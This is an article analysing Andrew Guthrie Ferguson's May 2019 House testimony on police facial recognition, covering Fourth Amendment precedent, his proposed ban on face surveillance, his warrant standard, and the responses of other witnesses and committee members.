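# Andrew Guthrie Ferguson's Testimony to Congress on Police Use of Facial Recognition

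## Police facial recognition and the Fourth Amendment before May 2019

Facial recognition software identifies people by measuring and matching their faces. By 2019 the FBI and some American police departments were using it, and Congress had passed no statute on when or how they could. On 22 May 2019 the House Committee on Oversight and Reform held a hearing on what the technology meant for civil rights and liberties. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor and one of five witnesses, told the committee that Congress should regulate police use rather than wait for the courts. He proposed that Congress ban scanning people without suspicion and require a warrant for searches aimed at a suspect.

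Ferguson taught at the University of the District of Columbia's David A. Clarke School of Law and had spent about ten years studying how surveillance technology affects constitutional rights and police power. His book *The Rise of Big Data Policing* (2017) argued, among other things, that data-driven policing inherits the racial history of police records. That year he also co-wrote a law professors' brief to the Supreme Court in *Carpenter v. United States*, supporting a man whose mobile phone location records police had obtained. The man won in 2018, and *Written Testimony of Professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2019) relies heavily on the decision.

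Much of Ferguson's statement concerns the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and whether looking for a face counts as a search.

### How a face search works

A search begins with a probe image, such as a still from a surveillance camera, a frame of a witness's phone video or a photograph of a suspect. Software converts the face into a "faceprint", a description in code. Ferguson (2021) explained in *Facial Recognition and the Fourth Amendment* that some programs measure the eyes, nose and mouth and the distances between them, while others compare the whole image. Newer ones may add skin texture, shadows or a three-dimensional model. The program then compares the probe with the faceprints in a database and returns the closest ones in order of similarity. An officer may get back twenty to fifty faces, from which an analyst picks one person to investigate, or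 nobody.

Kimberly Del Greco, an FBI official, described much the same procedure to the committee at an earlier hearing in March 2017. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2018), the printed record of that hearing, she said that the FBI treats a candidate as "an investigative lead only" and not as a positive identification. This caution is warranted because the software ranks faces by resemblance and can return a list of lookalikes that omits the person sought. Jason Chaffetz, then the committee's chairman, cited a test the FBI ran before deploying its system, in which roughly one search in seven returned only innocent people even though the person sought was in the database.

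### Police practice without a federal statute

Del Greco described two FBI operations. The first let police agencies search the mugshots in Next Generation Identification. The FBI had begun building this database in 2010 to replace its older fingerprint system, and Chaffetz put the cost at $1.2 billion. The second, the FACE Services Unit, compared probe photos from open FBI assessments and active investigations with photographs in state and federal collections.

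The second operation searched photos of people who had never been arrested. Chaffetz said that as of March 2017 the FBI had agreements allowing it to ask 18 states to search their own databases, including driver's licence photos. He added that 80 per cent of the photos in the FBI's network were non-criminal entries, from sources such as licences and passports, and that the FBI had used the technology for five years without publishing the privacy assessment the law required. He asked whether the government should hold images of everybody's face or only those of known criminals. Jim Jordan, a fellow Republican, said he was working with the Democrat Ted Lieu on model legislation.

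Two years later there was still no statute. Elijah Cummings, by then the committee's Democratic chairman, called the technology "virtually unregulated" in his opening remarks (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2019). He said that more than half of American adults were in facial recognition databases, perhaps without knowing it; an *Atlantic* headline had put the share at half in October 2016. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended changes to the FBI's system in 2016, including on accuracy, privacy and transparency. In April 2019 it listed six priority recommendations that the FBI had not fully carried out.

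Cummings said that Detroit and Chicago were rapidly expanding their use of facial recognition to track people in real time. But San Francisco had banned its use by city government the week before the hearing.

Ferguson sorted police uses of facial recognition into three categories. The first, which he called "face surveillance," was monitoring people in general, without suspicion of anyone in particular. The second, investigative face recognition, was using the software to identify or find a particular suspect. The third covered emergencies and purposes other than law enforcement, such as finding a lost child or identifying a crime victim. No federal law prohibited face surveillance or regulated investigative face recognition, so the Constitution was the only national limit, if it applied.

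### From *Katz* to *Dionisio*: the case against protection

Police conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they invade a reasonable expectation of privacy or trespass to gain information. To search, they generally need a warrant, which a judge issues on probable cause (more than a hunch, less than proof), unless a recognised exception applies. If their conduct is not a search, the Amendment does not require them to get a warrant, have any suspicion or keep a record.

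The privacy test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). Federal agents had listened electronically to Charles Katz's calls from a telephone booth, and the Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the booth was in a public place. Under the two-part test in Justice Harlan's concurring opinion, the person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to regard that expectation as reasonable.

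Congress followed in 1968 with the Wiretap Act, which regulates when police may intercept communications. Justice Samuel Alito held this up as an example in 2012, writing that after *Katz*, "Congress promptly enacted a comprehensive statute", and that wiretapping had since been governed mainly by that statute rather than by judges' rulings. Ferguson modeled his own warrant proposal on the Act.

*United States v. Dionisio* (1973) is the awkward precedent for claims that the Fourth Amendment protects faces. A grand jury had ordered about twenty people to supply voice recordings for comparison with intercepted calls, and Dionisio refused. The Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that people speak in front of others all the time and that a man cannot expect his voice to be private any more than he can expect "that his face will be a mystery to the world". The line about faces was only an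 analogy, and it described ordinary human hearing and sight, but lower courts took the same view. In *Rowe v. Burton* (1994), a federal court in Alaska wrote that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their physical characteristics, including their likeness.

A police officer may look at a face in the street, photograph it, and compare it with a book of mugshots. The argument against Fourth Amendment protection is that if none of these steps is a search, using software to do them faster is not a search either. Ferguson accepted that existing law could be read this way, and that on this reading people had little protection for their faces in public and none against police who collected face images and searched them later.

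Two further rules pointed the same way. Kaminski (2018), writing about *Carpenter v. United States*, described it as a "central truism" of American privacy law that people keep no expectation of privacy in information they share, which would seem to cover photographs uploaded to a social media company. The other rule limits who can sue. Most Fourth Amendment disputes arise when a criminal defendant asks a judge to exclude evidence, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court refused to hear a general challenge to mass surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that it had harmed them. Someone whose face is scanned without a match will seldom find out, let alone challenge the scan in court.

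### *Jones*, *Riley* and *Carpenter*: the doubts

Three later decisions weakened the step from "an officer could do this by hand" to "a machine may do it too".

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to the car of a man suspected of drug crimes and followed its movements for 28 days. The majority held narrowly that this was a search because the officers had trespassed on the car to get information. That reasoning does not apply to a camera, which records people without touching them or their property. But five Justices, in two concurring opinions, reasoned that long-term tracking could invade a reasonable expectation of privacy even on public roads, where any passer-by could have seen the car. Justice Alito wrote that society had never expected the police to catalogue a car's every movement over a very long period, because for the most part they could not have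 done so. He did not say when the tracking had become a search, but he concluded that four weeks was long enough.

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held unanimously that police needed a warrant to search an arrested person's smartphone. Police ordinarily need no warrant to search objects that an arrested person is carrying, such as a wallet or a cigarette packet, and officers in San Diego had treated a smartphone the same way. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed the "immense storage capacity" of phones and observed that searching one would typically expose more than the most exhaustive search of a house.

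Then came *Carpenter*, on 22 June 2018. Timothy Carpenter was a suspect in a string of robberies of electronics stores. Investigators used a court order under the Stored Communications Act, which demands less than probable cause, to obtain records from his phone companies showing which cell towers his phone had connected to. The Court held by five votes to four that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. Roberts relied on their "depth, breadth, and comprehensive reach" and on the fact that phones generate them automatically. It did not matter that a company held them. (Ferguson wrote that police obtained seven days of data. They in fact obtained 127 days; seven is the amount that the Court held sufficient to make a search.)

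A lawyer could reasonably extend this argument to faces. A city that stores its camera footage and can search it by face could work out where a person had been over weeks or months, much as investigators did with Carpenter's phone, even if the person carried nothing. Roberts had also rejected a "mechanical interpretation" of the older rule on shared information, so *Dionisio* might not settle the matter merely because it mentions faces.

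It is far from certain that *Carpenter* extends to facial recognition. Kaminski noted that Roberts repeatedly presented the ruling as tied to its facts, and Roberts wrote that it did not call conventional tools such as security cameras into question. How much a camera network reveals also depends on how many cameras a city has. And the reasoning about movements hardly applies to matching a suspect's photograph against mugshots or licence photos, which Ferguson thought was probably the most common police use. That search yields a name but not necessarily a history of where someone has been, and he thought the Court was unlikely to find that it violated the Fourth Amendment.

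### The five future-proofing principles

Ferguson tried to get past the uncertainty by asking what had worried the Justices in these cases. He published the idea in "Future-Proofing the Fourth Amendment" on the Harvard Law Review Blog on 25 June 2018, three days after *Carpenter*. The title fits Roberts's point that the Court's rule had to allow for "more sophisticated systems that are already in use or in development", a line he had taken from *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which police had pointed a heat sensor at a house. Ferguson set out five principles in his 2019 testimony.

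The anti-tracking principle is that technology that follows people's movements threatens their privacy and their freedom to associate. Ferguson drew it from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's warning in *Jones* that "awareness that the Government may be watching chills associational and expressive freedoms", and from Roberts's description of phone data as an "all-encompassing record of the holder's whereabouts".

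Under the anti-aggregation principle, police can invade privacy by collecting enough facts that are individually harmless. Roberts had made this point in *Riley* about the contents of a phone, which "reveal much more in combination than any isolated record".

The anti-permanence principle concerns storage, because police with an archive can investigate a person's past even if they suspected nothing at the time. In *Carpenter*, phone companies kept records for up to five years, so "the Government can now travel back in time to retrace a person's whereabouts", Roberts wrote.

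The anti-arbitrariness principle is that officials should not be free to choose whom they watch without some outside check. In discussing this principle, Ferguson quoted *Carpenter* on the Amendment's basic purpose, which is to protect people "against arbitrary invasions by governmental officials".

Last, the anti-pervasive surveillance principle treats widespread monitoring as a constitutional concern in itself. It comes from a statement, also repeated in *Carpenter*, that the framers of the Constitution wanted "to place obstacles in the way of a too permeating police surveillance".

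Ferguson argued that the more of these principles a surveillance system offends, the more likely the Supreme Court is to find that it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. This is his own reading of the cases, which he called "my interpretation" in 2019 and "my attempt to make sense of a muddled doctrinal landscape" in 2021. By then he counted six principles, having made a separate principle of the idea that digital methods are not equivalent to their older counterparts. The Court has not adopted his reading as a test. It has continued to use the language of reasonable expectations, most recently in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerned location data held by Google.

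Some of the five have firmer legal support than others. Tracking, aggregation and permanence come from Justices' statements about particular kinds of digital data. The other two come from broad statements of the Fourth Amendment's purpose, which judges have quoted for decades in all kinds of cases. The phrase "too permeating police surveillance" dates from a 1948 decision about a car passenger with counterfeit petrol coupons. Ferguson later conceded that it was "both vague and oddly unhelpful" when surveillance was already everywhere.

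Ferguson offered *Carpenter* as the clearest example of the principles, since the phone records conflicted with all five. But he had derived the principles largely from *Carpenter*, so the fit proves little. He also did not say how much weight each one carries, or how many a system must conflict with before a warrant is required. He told the committee that there would probably be no definitive answer on when a face search becomes a Fourth Amendment search until the Supreme Court decided a facial recognition case.

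## What Ferguson asked Congress to enact

Ferguson wanted Congress to act without waiting for that decision. Besides the ban on face surveillance, he proposed a standard for investigative face recognition that he called "probable cause-plus." It would require probable cause in a sworn affidavit and impose further duties like those in the Wiretap Act.

### Why Congress and not the courts

Courts make Fourth Amendment law one case at a time, often years after police have begun using a technology. Ferguson wrote that the Justices were "chasing an accelerating train" and would not catch up. At the House Committee on Oversight and Reform hearing, Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District of Columbia's delegate, asked him how a conservative Supreme Court would rule on facial recognition. He said that the Court might find a violation if police tracked people through a system of cameras, but that such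 cases "take a long time to get there". Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union, another witness, noted that *Carpenter* came two decades after Americans began using mobile phones.

Ferguson also argued that the constitutional system gives Congress the leading role in making such rules. He relied on Justice Alito, who had written in *Riley* that it would be "very unfortunate" to leave privacy mainly to federal courts "using the blunt instrument of the Fourth Amendment". But Alito supports only half of Ferguson's position. Dissenting in *Carpenter*, he preferred legislation to "an entirely new body of Fourth Amendment caselaw", while Ferguson wanted both.

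His third reason was that *Carpenter* suggests a constitutional minimum. Investigators there had followed a federal statute and still needed a warrant, so if Congress set too low a standard for face searches, judges could reject those searches too. (Ferguson wrote that the Court "struck down provisions" of the Stored Communications Act, but it held only that an order under the Act was not enough.)

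### Seven police uses

To show where that minimum might apply, Ferguson discussed three forms of face surveillance and four forms of investigative face recognition. The table gives his view of how the Fourth Amendment applies to each.

| Images searched | Identifying everyone, without suspicion | Looking for one suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Stored camera footage | Probably a search, and an unreasonable one | Possibly a search, depending on the camera network |
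| Live video | Probably the same, though the Court might allow it in some places | Unsettled |
| Images held by private companies | Probably a search, with some doubt about photos that people share | Unclear |
| Government photo databases | Not among his seven uses | Unlikely to violate the Fourth Amendment |

Ferguson asked Congress to ban face surveillance rather than require a warrant for it, because it catches everyone. The Supreme Court had worried about police tracking one car in *Jones* and one phone in *Carpenter*, but a city that identified every face on its cameras would be tracking its whole population. A warrant could not solve this problem, because no judge can find probable cause against everybody.

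Ferguson judged investigative searches by how much they revealed, not by whether police already had a suspect, since police had also suspected the defendants in *Jones*, *Riley* and *Carpenter*. A live alert reveals less than months of stored footage because it shows one location at one moment, but the system has to examine every passing face to produce it. Ferguson compared this to the Stingray, which picks out one mobile phone from all the signals nearby. Justice Department policy already required a warrant for Stingrays.

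Ferguson was not wholly consistent. He wrote that "the Fourth Amendment answer is unclear" on searching company-held images for a suspect. Four pages later he called a standard of this kind "likely constitutionally necessary" for searches of stored footage, and for searches of company-held images that carry data about time and place. The more cautious first view fits the law of 2019 better, since nobody could be sure that *Carpenter* extended to faces.

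Ferguson proposed requiring a warrant to search government photo databases, probably the most common police use of facial recognition, as a matter of policy. He did not claim that the Constitution required one. He defended the proposal on two grounds. The first was scale, since the FBI had access to a network of more than 400 million images and any agency could enlarge its database by buying pictures or copying them from the web. The second was automation, since police who need no reason to run a search can run one on every face their body cameras record, which no officer could do with a book of mugshots.

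The automation argument is a good reason to require some cause for each search, but it does not show that the standard must be as strict as the one for a wiretap. Ferguson himself later settled on a simpler standard for photo databases, proposing in 2021 an ordinary probable cause warrant in serious felony cases.

### The ban on face surveillance

Ferguson's proposed ban would cover all three kinds of face surveillance. It would bar police even from "building a system with the potential to arbitrarily scan and identify individuals" without suspicion. He made exceptions for emergencies and non-law-enforcement purposes, and left the rules for these to be written separately. His proposals did not cover private companies' own use of facial recognition, though he thought that might need legislation too.

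Ferguson gave three grounds for the ban besides the Fourth Amendment. One was freedom of speech and association. He gave the committee two hypothetical examples, each likely to trouble a different party. In the first, police put a camera outside a gun show and get a list of gun owners, regardless of what the legislature has decided about gun registries. In the second, undocumented immigrants avoid treatment because they fear a camera outside a hospital emergency room. He added that once police have a face, they can use any camera with the right software to find that person elsewhere in the city.

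People may stay away from protests simply because they expect to be identified, so this argument does not depend on police misusing what they learn. Ferguson cited press reports that officials had monitored Black Lives Matter activists. These reports are evidence that the authorities will watch protesters, but not of how many people stay at home as a result.

His second ground was racial justice. He expected police to use face surveillance most heavily on poor communities and communities of colour, as they had with earlier surveillance tools, and wrote that early adopters were already doing so. He wanted scrutiny of where police put cameras, which databases they searched and whom they targeted.

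The third concern was accuracy. A false match can lead to a dangerous encounter with armed officers, and Ferguson noted that error rates were higher for people of colour. A system that scanned 50,000 faces a day and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand would still send police after 50 innocent people daily. Better software would reduce this concern but not the one about free association, since a system that never made a mistake could identify everyone at a protest.

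### Probable cause-plus

For searches aimed at a suspect, Ferguson reduced the Wiretap Act to four requirements:

- probable cause that someone has committed a crime;
- minimization, which means limiting the collection of irrelevant communications;
- necessity, shown by a declaration that police have exhausted other means of investigation;
- a particularized statement of how long the interception will last and what type of communication police are seeking.

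His version for faces keeps the first requirement unchanged. Police would also have to explain how they would minimize the images of innocent people, and declare that they had no other way to identify the person. In place of the statement about time and type, they would say why they expected to find the target's face in a particular database. Ferguson applied this standard to all four investigative uses, including searches of mugshots.

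It is unclear how seriously Ferguson meant the necessity requirement. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* allows a judge to approve a wiretap before police have tried every other method, if the untried ones seem unlikely to succeed or too dangerous. Ferguson's wording, that there "were no other ways to obtain an identification", sounds stricter. Yet he left necessity out of both the short definition that opens his proposal and the versions he gave the committee aloud. Without the requirement, a detective could turn to the software before looking for witnesses and fingerprints.

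The requirement about databases would, oddly, be easiest to satisfy for the databases that contain the most innocent people. Police looking for an unknown man may not know whether he has ever been arrested, so they will struggle to explain why he should be among the mugshots. They can much more easily say that he probably has a driving licence.

Ferguson's four-part summary also omits much of what makes the Wiretap Act strict. The Act allows interception only for listed offences and for no more than 30 days at a time, although a judge may renew the order. The people named in an order must normally receive notice within 90 days of its end, and defendants can ask a court to exclude calls that police intercepted unlawfully. Ferguson's 2019 proposal has no equivalent of these rules, so police could get a warrant for a face search even for petty theft. In 2021 he called the analogy with the Act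 "admittedly imperfect". By then he wanted to limit face searches to serious crimes and give people civil remedies, including damages, when police broke the rules.

### An illustration: the shop robbery

An invented case shows how the two rules would work together. A man robs a corner shop, and its camera records his face. The detective has a clear still but no name, so she wants to search the county's mugshots.

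In her affidavit, she would describe the robbery and explain that the recording shows the man in the still committing it. She would say that nobody had recognised him from the picture and that police had found no usable fingerprints on the till. She would give a reason to expect him among the mugshots, perhaps that the shopkeeper heard him mention time in the county jail. She would also explain how she would record the search and what would happen to the pictures of other people that it returned. If the judge signed, the software might produce thirty lookalikes for her to check.

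Now suppose the police put a camera outside the shop and matched every passer-by against licence photos, in case the robber came back. That would be face surveillance, which Ferguson's ban would forbid. The police would have no reason to suspect the passers-by, so no affidavit could justify identifying them.

With a warrant, however, the police could set the same camera to look only for the robber. Under Ferguson's proposal, a warrant could authorise a real-time search for a single match but not a system programmed to give an alert "on all real time matches", although the camera scans every customer in both cases.

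### Written records and the defence

Ferguson valued the warrant process partly because it would create a record of each search. These records would show how often police used the technology and how well it worked, and auditors could check them for abuse. They would also show whether an officer had altered the photograph before searching. Six days before the hearing, the *Washington Post* had reported that police had searched with distorted images and pictures of celebrity lookalikes.

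The same records could help defendants. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the accused, known as Brady material. The records might show, for example, that the software ranked somebody else as a closer match.

Ferguson wrote only that the record would be "suitable to be provided" to defence lawyers. He set no deadline for handing it over and no penalty for withholding it. The U.S. Code has stricter rules for wiretaps. Prosecutors generally cannot use an intercepted call, or evidence derived from it, unless they give the defence the order and application at least ten days before trial. Covering derived evidence would be especially useful for face searches, because they usually give police a lead rather than an exhibit for the jury.

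Disclosure also conflicts with minimization. Deleting the pictures of the innocent people in a list of thirty lookalikes would help protect them, but the defendant may need those pictures. In 2021 Ferguson suggested deletion as a form of minimization, and a few pages later said that police should preserve the other matches for the defence. A statute could reconcile the two by requiring the pictures to be sealed, as the Wiretap Act does for recordings, but he did not propose this.

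### A federal floor

Ferguson wanted Congress to set a federal floor, meaning minimum protections that states and cities could strengthen but not weaken. Katie Hill, a California Democrat, told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that a city in her district was about to install thousands of cameras with facial recognition. She worried that people might be protected from warrantless surveillance in one state and lose that protection after driving a few miles. Ferguson answered that Congress should set the floor and let local governments build on it, "so you can have places like San Francisco".

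James Comer, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether the federal government needed to act before states and cities made their own rules. "I am not sure before," Ferguson said. He thought the matter serious enough for federal, state and city governments all to act quickly.

Under his plan, San Francisco could keep its complete ban, but no city could use face surveillance for ordinary policing. Hill's driver would still encounter different rules in different places, but some rules would apply everywhere. The Wiretap Act is a precedent for this too, since it governs both state and federal officers.

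### Delay, bystanders and lost children

Rashida Tlaib, a Democrat who represented part of Detroit, raised the objection that probable cause-plus would slow down police trying to catch someone. Neither she nor Ferguson agreed with it. "I don't think it is that hard," he told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, adding that judges could now handle warrants electronically on their iPads.

That deals with the time it takes to get a signature, but not with the work of showing necessity. It also doesn't deal with the traffic stop Ferguson himself had described, where a driver cannot or will not give identification. A quick face match would be useful there, but his rule would require an affidavit first.

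Urgent cases are another difficulty. When someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the U.S. Code allows specially designated officers to intercept a call first and apply for an order within 48 hours. Ferguson's emergency exception might allow something similar for facial recognition, but he described it as covering situations in which police are "not focused on ordinary law enforcement investigation", and it is hard to tell whether that includes the hunt for a gunman.

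Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican, asked whether police with a warrant could search camera footage for a face without gathering information on innocent people. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University's law school, said no, because the software must scan everybody to find one person. Ferguson agreed. He conceded that "even a probable cause standard may not be enough" and said police therefore also needed to minimize what they collected.

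Minimization works less well for facial recognition than for wiretaps. An officer listening to a wiretap can stop when the conversation turns to family matters. A face-matching system has to measure a face before it can rule it out as a match, so minimization can limit only what police keep and do afterwards. That limit is still useful, because a system that deletes non-matches immediately is much less dangerous than one that stores them for years.

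Ferguson's categories also leave a gap for people whom police want to find but do not suspect. Guliani told the committee about a request in Vermont for a face match on a fugitive's girlfriend, who was not suspected of any crime. This was not general monitoring, so the ban would not clearly apply. It also did not fit Ferguson's definition of investigative face recognition, which assumes that police suspect the person they are looking for. Police could get a warrant to look for her, or for any witness, if "probable cause" meant only that somebody had committed a crime. They could not if it meant probable cause against the person in the picture, even when that person was a witness who might clear an innocent suspect.

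Ferguson treated identifying crime victims as a purpose other than law enforcement, but murder investigations often begin with identifying the victim.

Ferguson himself raised the hardest case for the ban, which is finding a lost child in a city. To do this, a camera system must be able to pick out children and compare each one with the missing child's picture. He admitted that a society that builds such a system for this purpose has also "created the capabilities for police use". His warrant rule also conflicts with the ban, because police cannot search live video for one robber unless somebody has already built a system able to scan everyone, which the ban would forbid. He could have banned only the use of such a system without suspicion, but then the protection would depend on police obeying the rule and on later legislatures keeping it.

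By 2021 Ferguson had come to favor the ban. He wrote that he would vote to prohibit police from tracking even a suspect through stored or live camera footage. He kept probable cause-plus only as a fallback for legislatures that wanted to allow such tracking.

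## How civil liberties groups, police witnesses and committee members responded

None of the witnesses on 22 May 2019 defended the absence of rules on police use of facial recognition. Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Clare Garvie of Georgetown and Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, asked for a moratorium until there were rules. Cedric Alexander, a former police chief and the only other witness alongside Ferguson, doubted that a moratorium was the answer.

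### A pause or permanent rules

The three differed on when a moratorium should end. Guliani wanted it to last until Congress had decided by law which police uses, if any, to permit. Buolamwini told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that it should last until there was enough scientific evidence that the technology had matured. Garvie thought legislatures might be able to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. For example, she could accept police using the software to identify someone already in custody when fingerprinting had failed.

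Guliani also expected Congress to want "a flat-out ban" on some uses, including real-time tracking and identifying people at protests. Ferguson's proposed ban on face surveillance was similar, so they disagreed mainly about searches for a suspect. Ferguson would let police continue those searches under a warrant rule, but Guliani wanted the searches to stop while Congress gathered the facts.

Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, thought Ferguson had said "we should just ban it". Ferguson corrected him, saying he would ban face surveillance and regulate the rest. He added that "if we are not going to regulate we should push the pause button", because the technology was as dangerous as Jordan feared. A moratorium was therefore his second choice, but a national one would also require Congress to pass a law, and members who could not agree on rules might not agree on a pause either.

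In her written testimony, *Statement of Neema Singh Guliani*, Guliani (2019) asked Congress to press the FBI and other federal agencies to stop using facial recognition. Garvie pointed out that most state and local systems had been bought with federal grants, which gave Congress a say in how police used them.

Guliani also gave a reason to doubt that warrants would be enough, citing a study of drug search warrants in San Diego in which 98 per cent of the cocaine warrants targeted African American or Hispanic residents. Judges had approved all of them. Ferguson's warrants would demand more of police than these ordinary ones did, but his standard would not stop detectives from seeking face searches mainly in the same neighbourhoods.

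### The evidence for a moratorium

The best-known evidence in 2019 was the ACLU's test of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition product. The ACLU compared portraits of members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and the software falsely matched 28 members, three of whom sat on the committee. Guliani reported that 40 per cent of the false matches were members of colour and that the test cost $12.33.

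The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, disputed the ACLU's result in its *Statement to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform Regarding Facial Recognition*. The ACLU had counted as a match anything the software scored at 80 per cent confidence or higher, whereas Amazon recommended 99 per cent for police work. An Amazon executive said the false matches would have disappeared at 99 per cent.

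This is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of what the software could do, but it is less persuasive as a defence of how police used it, since no law made them follow Amazon's advice. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat and one of the 28, said that Amazon sold the product with 80 per cent as the default. Garvie said that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, had charged a person whom the software scored at 70 per cent, although it had scored somebody else at 90.

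Garvie testified about the pictures that police put into these systems. New York officers looking for a beer thief had searched with a photo of the actor Woody Harrelson. They had also pasted eyes or mouths from other people's photos onto a suspect's face. Police in at least six jurisdictions had submitted artists' sketches, which Garvie compared to a fingerprint laboratory drawing in missing ridges with a pen. She told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that better software would not solve this problem, because a search with the wrong face cannot produce a reliable answer.

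Defendants could seldom challenge such practices because they did not know about them. Garvie said that New York police had made close to 3,000 arrests with the help of facial recognition and that the vast majority of those defendants were never told. In Pinellas County, Florida, the sheriff's office had used the technology since 2001, but the public defender had reportedly never received information about it as Brady material. Guliani thought this secrecy explained why no federal appeals court had ruled on real-time face recognition or on searches of driver's licence databases. The secrecy also supports Ferguson's argument against waiting for the courts.

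Buolamwini had tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon guessed whether a face was male or female. The products were wrong no more than 1 per cent of the time for lighter-skinned men, but in the worst case more than 30 per cent of the time for darker-skinned women. These are not rates of false identification, because a program that guesses someone's sex does not compare the face with a database. A wrong guess therefore does not point police to an innocent person.

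ITIF complained that critics were confusing the two tasks. Buolamwini had correctly described the task she tested in her opening statement, but when William Lacy Clay, a Missouri Democrat, asked about the ACLU's false matches, she replied with her own error rates and did not repeat that they were for classifying gender. Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, later said that the technology "works only 30 percent of the time", which no witness had claimed.

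The direct evidence on matching was mixed. Guliani cited a 2012 study, co-written by an FBI expert, in which leading programs performed worse on African Americans and women. ITIF replied that the best program in recent federal tests made fewer errors on black women than on white men. Those tests checked whether two photos showed the same person, which is easier than finding one person among millions. Charles Romine, whose laboratory at the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the federal tests, told the committee in June that differences by race, sex and age remained, but he did not yet know whether they were significant.

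### The case against stopping

Alexander had spent forty years in policing and was a past president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives. He was nearly as critical of current practice as the other witnesses. He told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that police used the technology "sometimes prudently and wisely, sometimes recklessly" and had no agreed best practices. Most agencies had no internal means of detecting misuse. He considered San Francisco's ban "an understandable overreaction" given how little law there was.

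Alexander said that he cringed when he heard calls for a moratorium. He thought facial recognition could help keep communities safe, and said the country still faced serious threats. He argued that police needed training, standards and openness. Software companies, he said, sold departments a product without teaching officers its limits, and the police chief took the blame when something went wrong. He wanted companies to meet a standard before police used their products, and departments to tell residents what they had bought, why, and where it might fail.

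Alexander's conditions might have stopped much of the police use of facial recognition. He said that departments that could not explain the technology "should not be utilizing" it, and his impression was that training was "hit or miss". He did not name a case that facial recognition had solved, saying only that in his experience it had been useful "in some ways". Towards the end, Cummings suggested that Alexander had changed his mind a little about a moratorium. Alexander replied that he would still rather not see one, but that a pause would need considering if the problems were as serious as the panel believed. He first wanted to hear what the benefits had been.

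The think tank ITIF called bans and moratoriums "misguided" in a letter it sent to Cummings and Jordan on 21 May 2019, the day before the hearing. ITIF said police in Fort Worth, Texas, were using facial recognition to look online for missing children who might be victims of sex trafficking. It said officers could also use it to watch a stadium crowd for a person who had threatened an attack, or to investigate thefts too small to justify hours of searching by hand.

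The stadium example is a better argument against a moratorium than against Ferguson's plan, which allowed police with a warrant to look for one suspect and made an exception for emergencies. Small thefts are more of a problem for his plan, because few detectives would write an affidavit modelled on a wiretap application to find whoever took a parcel from a doorstep.

ITIF also cited a poll in which only 18 per cent of Americans favoured strict limits on facial recognition if these came at the expense of public safety. The question assumed that limits would make people less safe, which was in dispute. Without that condition, support was 26 per cent.

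Although it opposed bans, the letter recommended accuracy standards for any system bought with federal grants and guidance on telling the public when police used one. It also suggested that Congress consider requiring a warrant to track people's movements "by any means", including phones and licence plate readers, which was a broader rule on tracking than Ferguson had proposed.

### The FBI's defence

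Kimberly Del Greco of the FBI, who had also testified in 2017, appeared before the House Committee on Oversight and Reform on 4 June at a second hearing, where Ferguson was not a witness. She said the bureau already had strict rules and repeated that search results were only leads. Since early 2018 officers had needed training before they could search the FBI's database, and the FBI audited the agencies that used it every three years. She said the bureau did not use real-time facial recognition and, as far as she knew, had never experimented with it.

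Del Greco credited the technology with helping to capture a terrorist in Boston, locate a paedophile who had avoided police for 20 years, and identify a homicide suspect on the FBI's Ten Most Wanted list.

But the FBI had set these rules for itself, and no judge applied them. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, asked whether the bureau ever obtained a warrant before searching for a face. Del Greco answered that the mugshots all came from arrests and that the FBI did no real-time searching, but he did not say whether it obtained warrants. Guliani had given an example of how little the FBI might need to request a search. It had asked Vermont for one because someone had reportedly asked a gun shop "unusual and suspicious" questions.

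Del Greco also had little evidence that the rules worked. She reported 152,500 searches of the FBI's database between the 2017 fiscal year and April 2019, but could not say how many had led to arrests or convictions. She knew of no innocent person arrested because of a search, though the FBI had no database that would have shown such an arrest. Clay asked how often the bureau told defendants that it had used facial recognition. "I don't believe that is part of the process," Del Greco replied. Prosecutors decided in each case whether to tell the defence about the other candidates.

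Gretta Goodwin of the Government Accountability Office testified that five of the office's six recommendations were still open. She said about 640 million photos were available to FBI searches. Under questioning from Jordan, she agreed that the FBI had published its privacy documents late and had not properly tested its system before using it. Del Greco replied that the FBI had since completed further accuracy tests and that the Justice Department disagreed with the auditors about what privacy law required. Jordan asked how the committee could trust the FBI's strict policies when it "didn't follow the rules when you set the thing up".

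The day before, a coalition that included the ACLU and the NAACP had written to the committee to ask for a halt to the use of facial recognition by police and immigration enforcement until Congress had fully debated the matter. The letter appears in Gutierrez (2019), *LGBT Tech Signs ACLU Coalition Letter Calling for Federal Moratorium*.

### Agreement between the parties

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that had sent the committee its own report on facial recognition, wrote of the first hearing that the members' "only conflict seemed to be who could express the most outrage".

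Republicans and Democrats worried about different abuses. Jordan cited the tax agency's targeting of people for their political beliefs and bias at the FBI, and objected that no elected official had approved the bureau's access to licence photos. Many Democrats were more concerned about heavily policed black neighbourhoods and Amazon's sales to the government. Both parties feared that officials would use the technology against people for their opinions.

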